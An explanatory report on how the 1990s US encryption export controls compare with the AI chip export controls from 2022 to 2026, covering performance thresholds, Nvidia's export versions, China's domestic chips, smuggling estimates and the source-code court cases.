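# Encryption export controls as a precedent in the AI chip export debate

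## What did the United States restrict in the 1990s, and what does it restrict now?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips, the processors (mostly data-centre GPUs) used to train and run large AI models. Critics often compare these restrictions with its 1990s limits on exporting strong encryption, which it largely lifted in 1999 and 2000, and they expect the chip restrictions to be mostly lifted too. Supporters reply that anyone can copy code, but only a few factories can make advanced chips.

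The 1990s encryption rules and today's AI chip rules are both export controls, meaning laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Neither has limited what Americans can buy at home. In both cases, officials set a numerical threshold above which the seller needs a licence, based on key length for encryption and a measure of processing speed for chips.

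### The encryption controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the US government put it on the Munitions List, which also covers tanks and missiles. A company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad applied to the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The NSA read foreign traffic most easily when the encryption was weak or missing, so every strong American product sold overseas could deprive it of a source of intelligence.

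By the early 1990s encryption had spread to ordinary office software, and software firms wanted to sell the same product worldwide. In 1992 the government reached a compromise with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. After a quick review, firms could export mass-market programs that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a key of no more than 40 bits.

Key length matters because an attacker who has no better method can try every key, and each added bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. The US government's own civilian standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and two larger parallel computers to find the key to a session encrypted with the 40-bit export-grade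 protection in Netscape's web browser. The search took eight days and covered a little over half of the possible keys. At the same rate, searching that share of the 56-bit keys would have taken about 1,400 years.

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton issued Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the control of the Commerce Department, whose export office is now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A rule published that December let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building "key recovery" into future products and reported their progress every six months. Key recovery meant a way for the government to obtain a user's key, typically through key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy. The administration had already tried to promote escrow with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip with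 built-in government access.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. At the end of that year the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports with longer keys to banks, insurers and some other buyers. On 16 September 1999, while lawsuits over the export of code were still in the courts, the White House announced that it would relax the controls much further. The resulting rule, issued in January 2000, allowed exports of products with any key length to non-government customers in almost every country after a single technical review. If a product counted as "retail", the seller could also supply foreign governments. Another rule in October 2000 removed most of the remaining restrictions on exports to the European Union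 and eight other countries. The controls were largely lifted but not abolished, since some review and reporting duties remained, as did the bans on sales to embargoed states.

Clinton's order is still in use. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites it as one of its legal authorities in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened the way for sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China.

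### The chip controls

BIS issued the first chip controls on 7 October 2022. Sellers now needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send China any chip that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the links that let many chips work as one machine. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI models at the time, reached both, at about 4,990 and exactly 600. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment. It covered chips made abroad with American technology, which was essential because Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan.

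In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which Nvidia had by then designed around. The revised rule requires a licence at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, whatever the chip's link speed. TPP is again speed multiplied by bit length. The rule also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop sellers from avoiding the controls by splitting a powerful design into smaller chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into the strictest class if its density reaches 5.92. Sellers may export a weaker class of data-centre chips only after notifying BIS. This class starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

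The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world in three tiers. Close allies would have bought chips freely, while arms-embargoed countries, including China, would have remained shut out. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a critical commentary from a Washington technology think tank, counts 120 countries in the middle tier, including Israel, India and Singapore, which would have faced a cap on the chips they could receive. The default cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed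 most of it, including the category for model weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

In the same period, the US government tightened and then loosened its limits on the chips that Nvidia could sell to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits and sold it there without a licence until April 2025, when the government told the company that it needed one. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the change, according to ITIF. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as the legal news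 site JD Supra reported.

BIS put that announcement into law on 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its own memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a "presumption of denial", under which officials expect to refuse, to case-by-case review. The TPP limit is more than four times the level at which a chip needs a licence. It also closely fits the named products, such as the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900.

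The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to certify that sales will not delay any American customer's order, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised outsiders from using the chips remotely. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers expected Chinese factories to make that year.

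Trade started slowly, partly because China had its own permission system. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Sales then picked up, and in the third quarter Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecast no longer included any such sales. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US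 Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia is no longer shipping the chips. Even before that, China had been refusing most H200 deliveries, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

That same week BIS closed a gap that had existed since the start. US export law had not stopped a Chinese company that could not import a chip from renting time on one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. Under the new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters or a parent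 in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American companies operating there.

As of early December 2026, a US company may apply to export chips to China up to the level of the H200 and MI325X, and BIS will consider each case. Morrison Foerster do not list this January policy among the changes in the November rule. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both ceilings and still face a presumption of denial. A chip below all the 2023 thresholds needs no licence on performance grounds, although BIS can impose a licence requirement at short notice, as it did with the H20. The H200 remains eligible for a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it.

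### Weaker versions for export

Under a numerical limit, a manufacturer knows exactly how much it has to remove. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In 1996, Lotus used 64-bit keys in the international edition of Notes, its corporate email program, but encrypted 24 of those bits so that the NSA could recover them. The NSA then had to search only 40 bits, while everyone else had to search all 64.

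Nvidia has done the same with chips. Within weeks of the October 2022 rule, it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links between chips but the same computing speed. After the 2023 revision made link speed irrelevant, Nvidia reduced computing speed instead to make the H20. The figures below are rounded from the chips' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
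|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 2,000 | Meets both 2022 tests |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | 2,000 | Below the 2022 link limit, above the 2023 TPP limit |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 limits; licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H20 is 30 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit. It also shows why people can disagree about how weak an export chip is. ITIF calls it comparable to the H100, while Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it is six times less powerful than the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100. The second description is much more accurate for arithmetic speed. But Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast, because the 2023 rule did not measure memory, as the January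 2026 rule does. Fast memory matters a great deal for running a finished model, rather than training one.

The parallel with encryption holds only in part. A buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by installing more of them, though this takes more money and electricity, whereas using more 40-bit browsers does not make a connection secure. Foreign use of 40-bit encryption was also close to what the NSA wanted, since the agency could read the traffic. Every H20 that reaches China, by contrast, adds to the country's compute, the processing power available for AI, so officials who allow the sale need some other reason for it.

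### Denying a technology or delaying it

An export control may aim to keep a technology out of a country altogether, or only to delay it and limit how much arrives. Much of the disagreement over whether the encryption controls "failed" comes from judging them against different aims. They did not keep strong encryption out of other countries, since it was in use around the world by 2000, but that was probably never the aim. A National Research Council committee that interviewed senior officials concluded in 1996 that the controls existed mainly to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government some influence over how companies developed it. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access. If the aim was delay, each year that foreign customers used 40-bit products was a gain, to be weighed against lost sales and weaker security for users.

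The aim of the chip controls is harder to state because it has changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the 2022 rule as a way to keep advanced computing out of Chinese military programmes. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that the United States should hold as large a lead as possible in such technologies. That is a policy of delay with no natural end date. The January 2026 rule kept the language of superiority but used it to justify sales. Kessler argued in a BIS press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Ten months later, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) gave the new rule's purpose as stopping Chinese users from getting round the restrictions through foreign data centres, which is much closer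 to denial. Tang and Tran had already complained in February that Washington had not decided whether to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions in which it develops.

ITIF calls the chip controls largely a failure "since day one" and cites analysts who expected Huawei's 2025 chips to match the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. That forecast counts against the controls if their goal was to deny China advanced chips, but if the goal was delay, it implies a lag of about three years. Whether the controls achieved a delay depends on how long the lag would have been if Nvidia had kept selling freely.

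## Will chip controls strengthen foreign rivals, as critics say encryption controls did?

Some critics believe China would be further behind today if Nvidia had kept selling freely there, because Chinese companies would have had less reason to buy Huawei's chips. They cite encryption controls as one historical example. James Lewis, a technology policy fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, made this argument in an essay the center published.

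According to Lewis, American software makers started with a lead, but foreign companies were displacing them while the encryption controls lasted. Foreign sellers advertised their products as "ITAR-free", meaning free of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern exports of items on the Munitions List. After the government removed the restrictions, American firms outcompeted these rivals and came to dominate internet software and services. Lewis describes similar damage in other industries, but without the recovery. The European Union subsidised its own parts industry after the United States made it hard for European satellite makers to use American parts, and Turkey developed the Bayraktar after the United States refused to sell it drones.

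Lewis therefore expects the chip controls to strengthen China's chip industry. He accepts that export controls can make an adversary's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but he thinks these effects are too small to make up for the harm to American companies. In *H200*, a version of the essay republished during the debate over sales of that chip, he gives the lesson as "capture the market to advance US interests".

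ITIF makes a similar case but puts more weight on research budgets. It argues that US sales alone cannot pay for each new generation of chips, so a company that loses China has less to spend on the next one, while its former customers' money goes to Chinese competitors. ITIF's main example is Huawei. In 2019 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip. After US restrictions ended that arrangement, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it had a slightly better version, the 910B. ITIF still supports the limits on chipmaking equipment because, it says, "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

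### Did foreign companies displace American ones?

American companies still had their lead in 1996, despite strict export controls on encryption. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that foreign vendors had "yet to fill the void" left by the missing American products. Most customers wanted encryption built into the word processor or email system they already used, not a separate program, and American companies made most of that software. The Commerce Department and the NSA had looked for general-purpose software with encryption from foreign manufacturers and found none.

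Stand-alone encryption products were much easier to find abroad, though some were poor. The council's committee read the brochures and manuals for several and found that one British product accepted single-character keys and an Israeli one let the user set the minimum key length at zero. The committee had no reason to think that American stand-alone products were better on average.

Three years later the foreign industry was larger. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a George Washington University survey, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. They also listed 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, and judged the products comparable in quality to American ones.

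Lewis is right about the advertising. Data Fellows, a Finnish company, told customers that its products were not subject to ITAR, although the United States had moved commercial encryption out of ITAR in 1996. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys and no backdoors. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that strengthened the encryption between an export-grade browser and a website from 40 bits to 128.

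The clearest case of displacement is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It could offer banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, according to a report by a US government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues reproduce. So American companies had lost sales of much larger products because of a limit on one feature. Check Point, an Israeli company that led the world market for firewalls, is a weaker example because it earned 45% of its revenue in the United States, where its American competitors could sell encryption of any strength.

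The survey does not show how much American companies lost overall. It counted products rather than sales, so a free program written by one person counted the same as a successful commercial system. Part of its funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls. The December 1997 count had also found 963 American products, about 300 more than the foreign total.

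### The forecasts of lost sales

The National Research Council collected several industry estimates of the controls' financial cost, which varied widely. The Software Publishers Association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while the Business Software Alliance estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk that year. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of large computer companies, predicted that in 2000 the controls would threaten $3 billion to $6 billion in sales of encryption products, plus $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of accompanying computer systems.

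Much of the gap came from different ways of counting lost sales. If a foreign bank rejected an office program because its encryption was weak, the loss could be counted as the value of the encryption or the price of the whole program. Companies also didn't always know why a customer had chosen a competitor, or even that the customer had been looking. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100 and concluded that such figures were a poor basis for policy.

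Later forecasts were just as large. In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted losses of up to $96 billion over five years (McCullagh, 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). These predictions cannot be tested, because they assumed that the controls would continue and the government lifted most of them in January 2000. *Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service report (Elwell, 2000), judged the economic cost of all recent US export controls to be small, at between $500 million and $14 billion. But this estimate measured the overall loss to the American economy, which is normally only a fraction of lost sales, so it does not refute the industry's numbers.

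Events after 2000 fit Lewis's account only loosely. American companies came to dominate internet software and services, but not the market for encryption products. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the 1999 George Washington survey and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Very few of the products from the 1999 survey remained. If American firms could recover so quickly, the controls had probably not built up lasting competitors. Lewis could reply that the government relaxed the controls just in time. The National Research Council had warned that companies rarely replace the software their business runs on, so a foreign supplier that got in first might be hard to remove.

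### The case that the controls worked

Supporters of the encryption controls argued that the controls had delayed the worldwide use of strong encryption, and the National Research Council largely agreed. American products made up more than half of world sales of information technology, and the controls kept strong encryption out of most of the products sold abroad. People could download a strong program from the internet, but few companies would rely on software that didn't come from a reputable vendor. As a result, much of the traffic that intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. The council added that few Americans used encryption either, so some of the delay came from a lack of interest in security.

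The delay also affected people the government didn't want to spy on. Netscape's downloadable browser had to meet the export limit because foreigners could download it too. Many more Americans used the download than the stronger version sold in a box.

Encryption controls were least effective against the most capable foreign governments. Major powers designed their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice, so they did not need American products. Chip controls target China, a major power, so they can work only if China finds it much harder to make its own AI chips than to design its own ciphers.

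### Can China make its own chips?

A few people with the right training can design a cipher and write a program that uses it. Wolfe (1998) argued in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, that American cryptographers had "no monopoly on the mathematical knowledge". By 1999 at least 54 foreign products used IDEA, a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland. When the US government invited designs for a successor to DES, ten of the fifteen candidates came from abroad, and the winner was Belgian.

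An advanced AI chip depends on companies with few competitors or none. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and TSMC manufactures them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had to do without them. In 2025 it was making chips with a 7-nanometre process and was reportedly close to 5, according to ITIF, while TSMC was at 2. (Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips.)

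Export officials use the term "foreign availability" for whether buyers can get a comparable product from a country that does not restrict it. Encryption products were widely available abroad, and the countries with the most in the 1999 survey were Britain, Germany and Canada, all American allies. For AI chips, the main alternatives to American suppliers depend on the same factories in Taiwan and the same Dutch and Japanese equipment. US or allied rules cover both the factories and the equipment, which leaves Chinese production as the remaining alternative.

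Chinese production is growing but still small. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The estimate that Tang and Tran cite implies that all Chinese factories together would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. Huawei also used shell companies to get about two million chip components from Taiwan's TSMC, according to congressional testimony reported by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

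Huawei's 910C has fallen short of the forecast, cited by ITIF, that it would match Nvidia's H100. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026), a trade news article, puts the 910C at 60–70% of the H100's performance when running language models, and at about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's newer B300 in low-precision arithmetic, which is common in running models. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that Huawei was still behind a chip from 2022 while Nvidia had already produced a faster one.

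Huawei is trying to catch up. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, reports that Huawei plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027 and is looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt. The training version will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). But Huawei also admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand, which will limit its sales abroad.

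China also has a government prepared to spend heavily for decades, an advantage the small encryption companies of the 1990s lacked. It created a 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) chip fund in 2024, after earlier funds in 2014 and 2019. The 2014 fund weakens the argument that the chip controls caused the drive for self-sufficiency, since it came eight years before them. But Lewis thinks American limits on computer exports in the 1990s had already encouraged China to invest.

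### Would selling more chips keep the market?

Nvidia has already lost most of its Chinese business. It sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped shipments, and only about $50 million in the quarter to October. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claims, based on Huawei's own data, that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Smaller companies have gained too. Revenue at Biren, a Chinese chip designer, rose nearly twentyfold in a year, to $184 million in the first half of 2026, according to Hart.

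Losing sales in China has so far not left Nvidia short of money for research, which ITIF had feared. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% in a year. Hopper chips sold to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of the total. Nvidia forecast $130 billion in total revenue for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It would presumably have earned even more with China open, but the lost sales matter less while it struggles to make enough chips for other customers than they would in a slump.

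If Lewis's history carried over to chips, relaxing the controls should have brought customers back. In 2000 foreign buyers were free to choose American software, and many did. The January 2026 decision to license the H200 was a partial test of this, and Tang and Tran concluded a month later that it did not appear to be changing China's push for self-sufficiency. They cited reports that Chinese regulators were making some companies buy domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio before they could import foreign ones, and warning others to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They thought Chinese companies might use the H200 as a stopgap until domestic supply improved. February was early to judge, but China later refused most deliveries, which supports their conclusion.

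Encryption offers a small precedent for a government considering a shift to domestic suppliers. Hoffman and colleagues recount that in early 1999, after Indian defence researchers warned that American encryption exports were too weak to rely on, an Indian government commission said it might require the country's financial institutions to buy Indian security software. Lifting the US controls removed that complaint. But China objects to depending on American suppliers at all, and the 2025 ban on the H20 can only have strengthened that objection. Critics of the controls can fairly say that the H200 offer came too late.

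Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, doubts that an earlier offer would have worked for long. He told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent indefinitely "isn't realistic" given its industrial policy, and that the controls buy time. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, said the main limit on China's production of AI chips is its access to advanced manufacturing equipment.

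If Sanders is right, selling H200s would do little to hold Huawei back now, because Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. The sales would mainly give Chinese AI companies more compute. They could hurt Huawei later, once it has enough equipment to meet demand and has to compete for customers. That is a reason to keep the equipment controls whatever happens to chip sales, and Sanders and ITIF agree on this point.

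## Is a chip easier to control than code?

A chip is easier to control than code, mainly because people can't copy it the way they copy a program. One person can supply the whole world with a program by putting it online, but smugglers have to carry crates of AI chips across a border. They still moved a great many in 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, and they need less of it when someone else has already trained the model they want.

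### How encryption software got out

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. A friend uploaded it to American bulletin boards and discussion groups, and people in other countries soon had copies. Volunteers released the next major version from Amsterdam and Auckland in September 1992, so that nobody had to export it from the United States. That version used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys, at a time when American firms could easily export only software with 40-bit keys.

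US Customs began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book, because export controls did not cover books. The State Department had confirmed this in 1994, when it told the engineer Phil Karn that he could send a cryptography textbook abroad but needed a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code.

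In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code for version 5.0, which filled more than 6,000 pages. More than 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting it, then put the program online. This made it available worldwide without breaking export law.

### What the courts held about source code

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a munitions licence. He sued in 1995. The next year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She then held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce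 Department rules that had replaced them.

A Ninth Circuit appeals panel upheld the district judge's ruling two to one in May 1999, on narrow grounds. The encryption export rules let officials refuse a licence for vague national security reasons, with no firm deadline or court review. The panel held that this was an unlawful prior restraint on cryptographers who used source code to express scientific ideas. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open the status of compiled code, which normally only machines read.

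That opinion never became a lasting precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the January 2000 rule let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government. The appeals court then sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein challenged what remained of the controls, but in 2003 Patel dismissed the case and told him to return if the government made a concrete threat against him.

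Other courts ruled differently. A federal judge in Washington had rejected Karn's challenge in 1996. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls. The lawsuits probably put pressure on the White House, but no final appeals court ruling forced it to give up the controls.

Nvidia cannot make the free-speech argument that was used against encryption controls. A company that ships a GPU to Shanghai is not publishing an idea, and a licence requirement does not stop anyone from writing about how the chip works. A court challenge to the chip controls would need a different legal basis.

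### What makes compute controllable

Researchers who favour regulating AI through its hardware point to four properties of compute:

- **It is detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of American homes, and needs a large building with heavy cooling.
- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time.
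- **It is quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- **It comes from few suppliers,** as the previous section described.

Algorithms and data have much less of all this, since anyone can copy them once they are public.

Detectability is the weakest of the four for export enforcement, because it is a property of data centres rather than chips. A server with eight H100s fits on a pallet and looks much like any other server. Analysts who find a large data centre in satellite images cannot tell whose chips are in it or what those chips are running. Owners might also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site.

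Excludability, or how easily people can be kept from using something, matters more. Chips are excludable enough that even an imperfect control can be useful. If a smuggler gets 1,000 H100s to one buyer in China, the next buyer needs another shipment. Stopping half of all shipments would therefore roughly halve the supply, unless smugglers responded by sending more. Stopping half the copies of PGP would have achieved almost nothing, because anyone with a remaining copy could make more.

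### How many chips get through

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate Tavenner cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Together, those chips had as much compute as one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

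The number of smuggled chips is small compared with Nvidia's shipments but large compared with Huawei's expected output. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped four million Hopper chips over that generation's lifetime, plus six million Blackwell processors, which it packages in pairs. Counting each pair as one chip, that makes about seven million, of which the smuggled chips would be around 6%. But the smuggled chips averaged 225,000 a year, more than the 200,000 advanced chips that Kessler, the head of BIS, thought Huawei could make in 2025.

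The smuggled quantities also look large compared with China's legal imports. An H100 has nearly seven times the processing performance of an H20, so if all the smuggled chips were as fast as an H100, they matched the performance of about three million H20s. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell roughly one million H20s in China in 2024, and the US government interrupted sales in April 2025. Over those two years, smuggling may well have brought in more capacity for training models than Nvidia's legal sales did.

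The estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and news investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have used these cases to model the total. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that it matters a lot whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. The true total would be twice the known volume if 50% is hidden, and ten times if 90% is. An earlier CNAS estimate for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 smuggled chips to several hundred thousand, with a middle figure of 140,000.

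One of the larger prosecutions became public on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Justice Department said the Texas company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or 1% of the two-year estimate.

Feldgoise gives two reasons why the trade is hard to police. Most of the chips are made outside the United States, where American investigators can't easily reach. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales.

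BIS can also act without a conviction. On 23 November 2026 it moved to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on its Entity List, which would stop the company from buying advanced chips without a US licence. Six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were on the same notice. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. That is a lower standard than proof that they had diverted anything. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

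Feldgoise thinks enforcement can't prevent all smuggling and should aim to break up the large rings. Some members of Congress want location verification to help find them.

### The 1990s limits on computers

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers as well as encryption. Although the computers were physical goods, they were not easy to control for long. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 a seller needed a licence to send China or Russia a computer above 2,000 MTOPS for military use or 7,000 MTOPS for civilian use.

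Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to fall under the controls. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 exceeded the 2,000 limit, and Apple made a television advertisement showing the computer guarded by tanks. The government kept raising the threshold, and by early 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of six years earlier.

Buyers could also combine weaker machines. In 1994 two NASA researchers, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, linked 16 ordinary PCs into a single system called Beowulf, and other laboratories copied the approach. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the computer controls were ineffective, partly because of such clustering. The government replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006.

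The AI chip limits have already run into some of the same trouble. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's $1,599 graphics card for gamers, exceeded the 4,800 TPP threshold when BIS revised the rules in October 2023, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for much faster chips, including the H200.

Officials raised the MTOPS limits on computer exports largely because they could not control machines that shops sold by the million. H200s are not sold that way, so BIS could have kept refusing licences for them, but the administration chose to allow sales. Clustering is also a less effective way around the controls than it was, because they now apply to the individual chips a buyer would want to cluster, although a Chinese company can still combine weaker ones.

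### What CoCom achieved

The longest-running precedent for hardware controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used it to keep computers, machine tools and other advanced goods from the Soviet bloc.

Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, is more sceptical. It accepts that the West kept its technological lead and that CoCom plausibly helped, but puts more weight on the Soviet economy's failure to absorb new technology.

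*Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a Defense Department official who said in 1978 that controls had contributed to a US lead of 2–5 years in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and neither shows how large the lead would have been without CoCom.

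Both works describe extensive evasion. In the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were trying to obtain foreign technology, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, and in the 1970s CoCom's members sought thousands of exceptions a year to sell restricted goods. Galeev and Sastry found only one violation that led to a strong American response. In that case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers.

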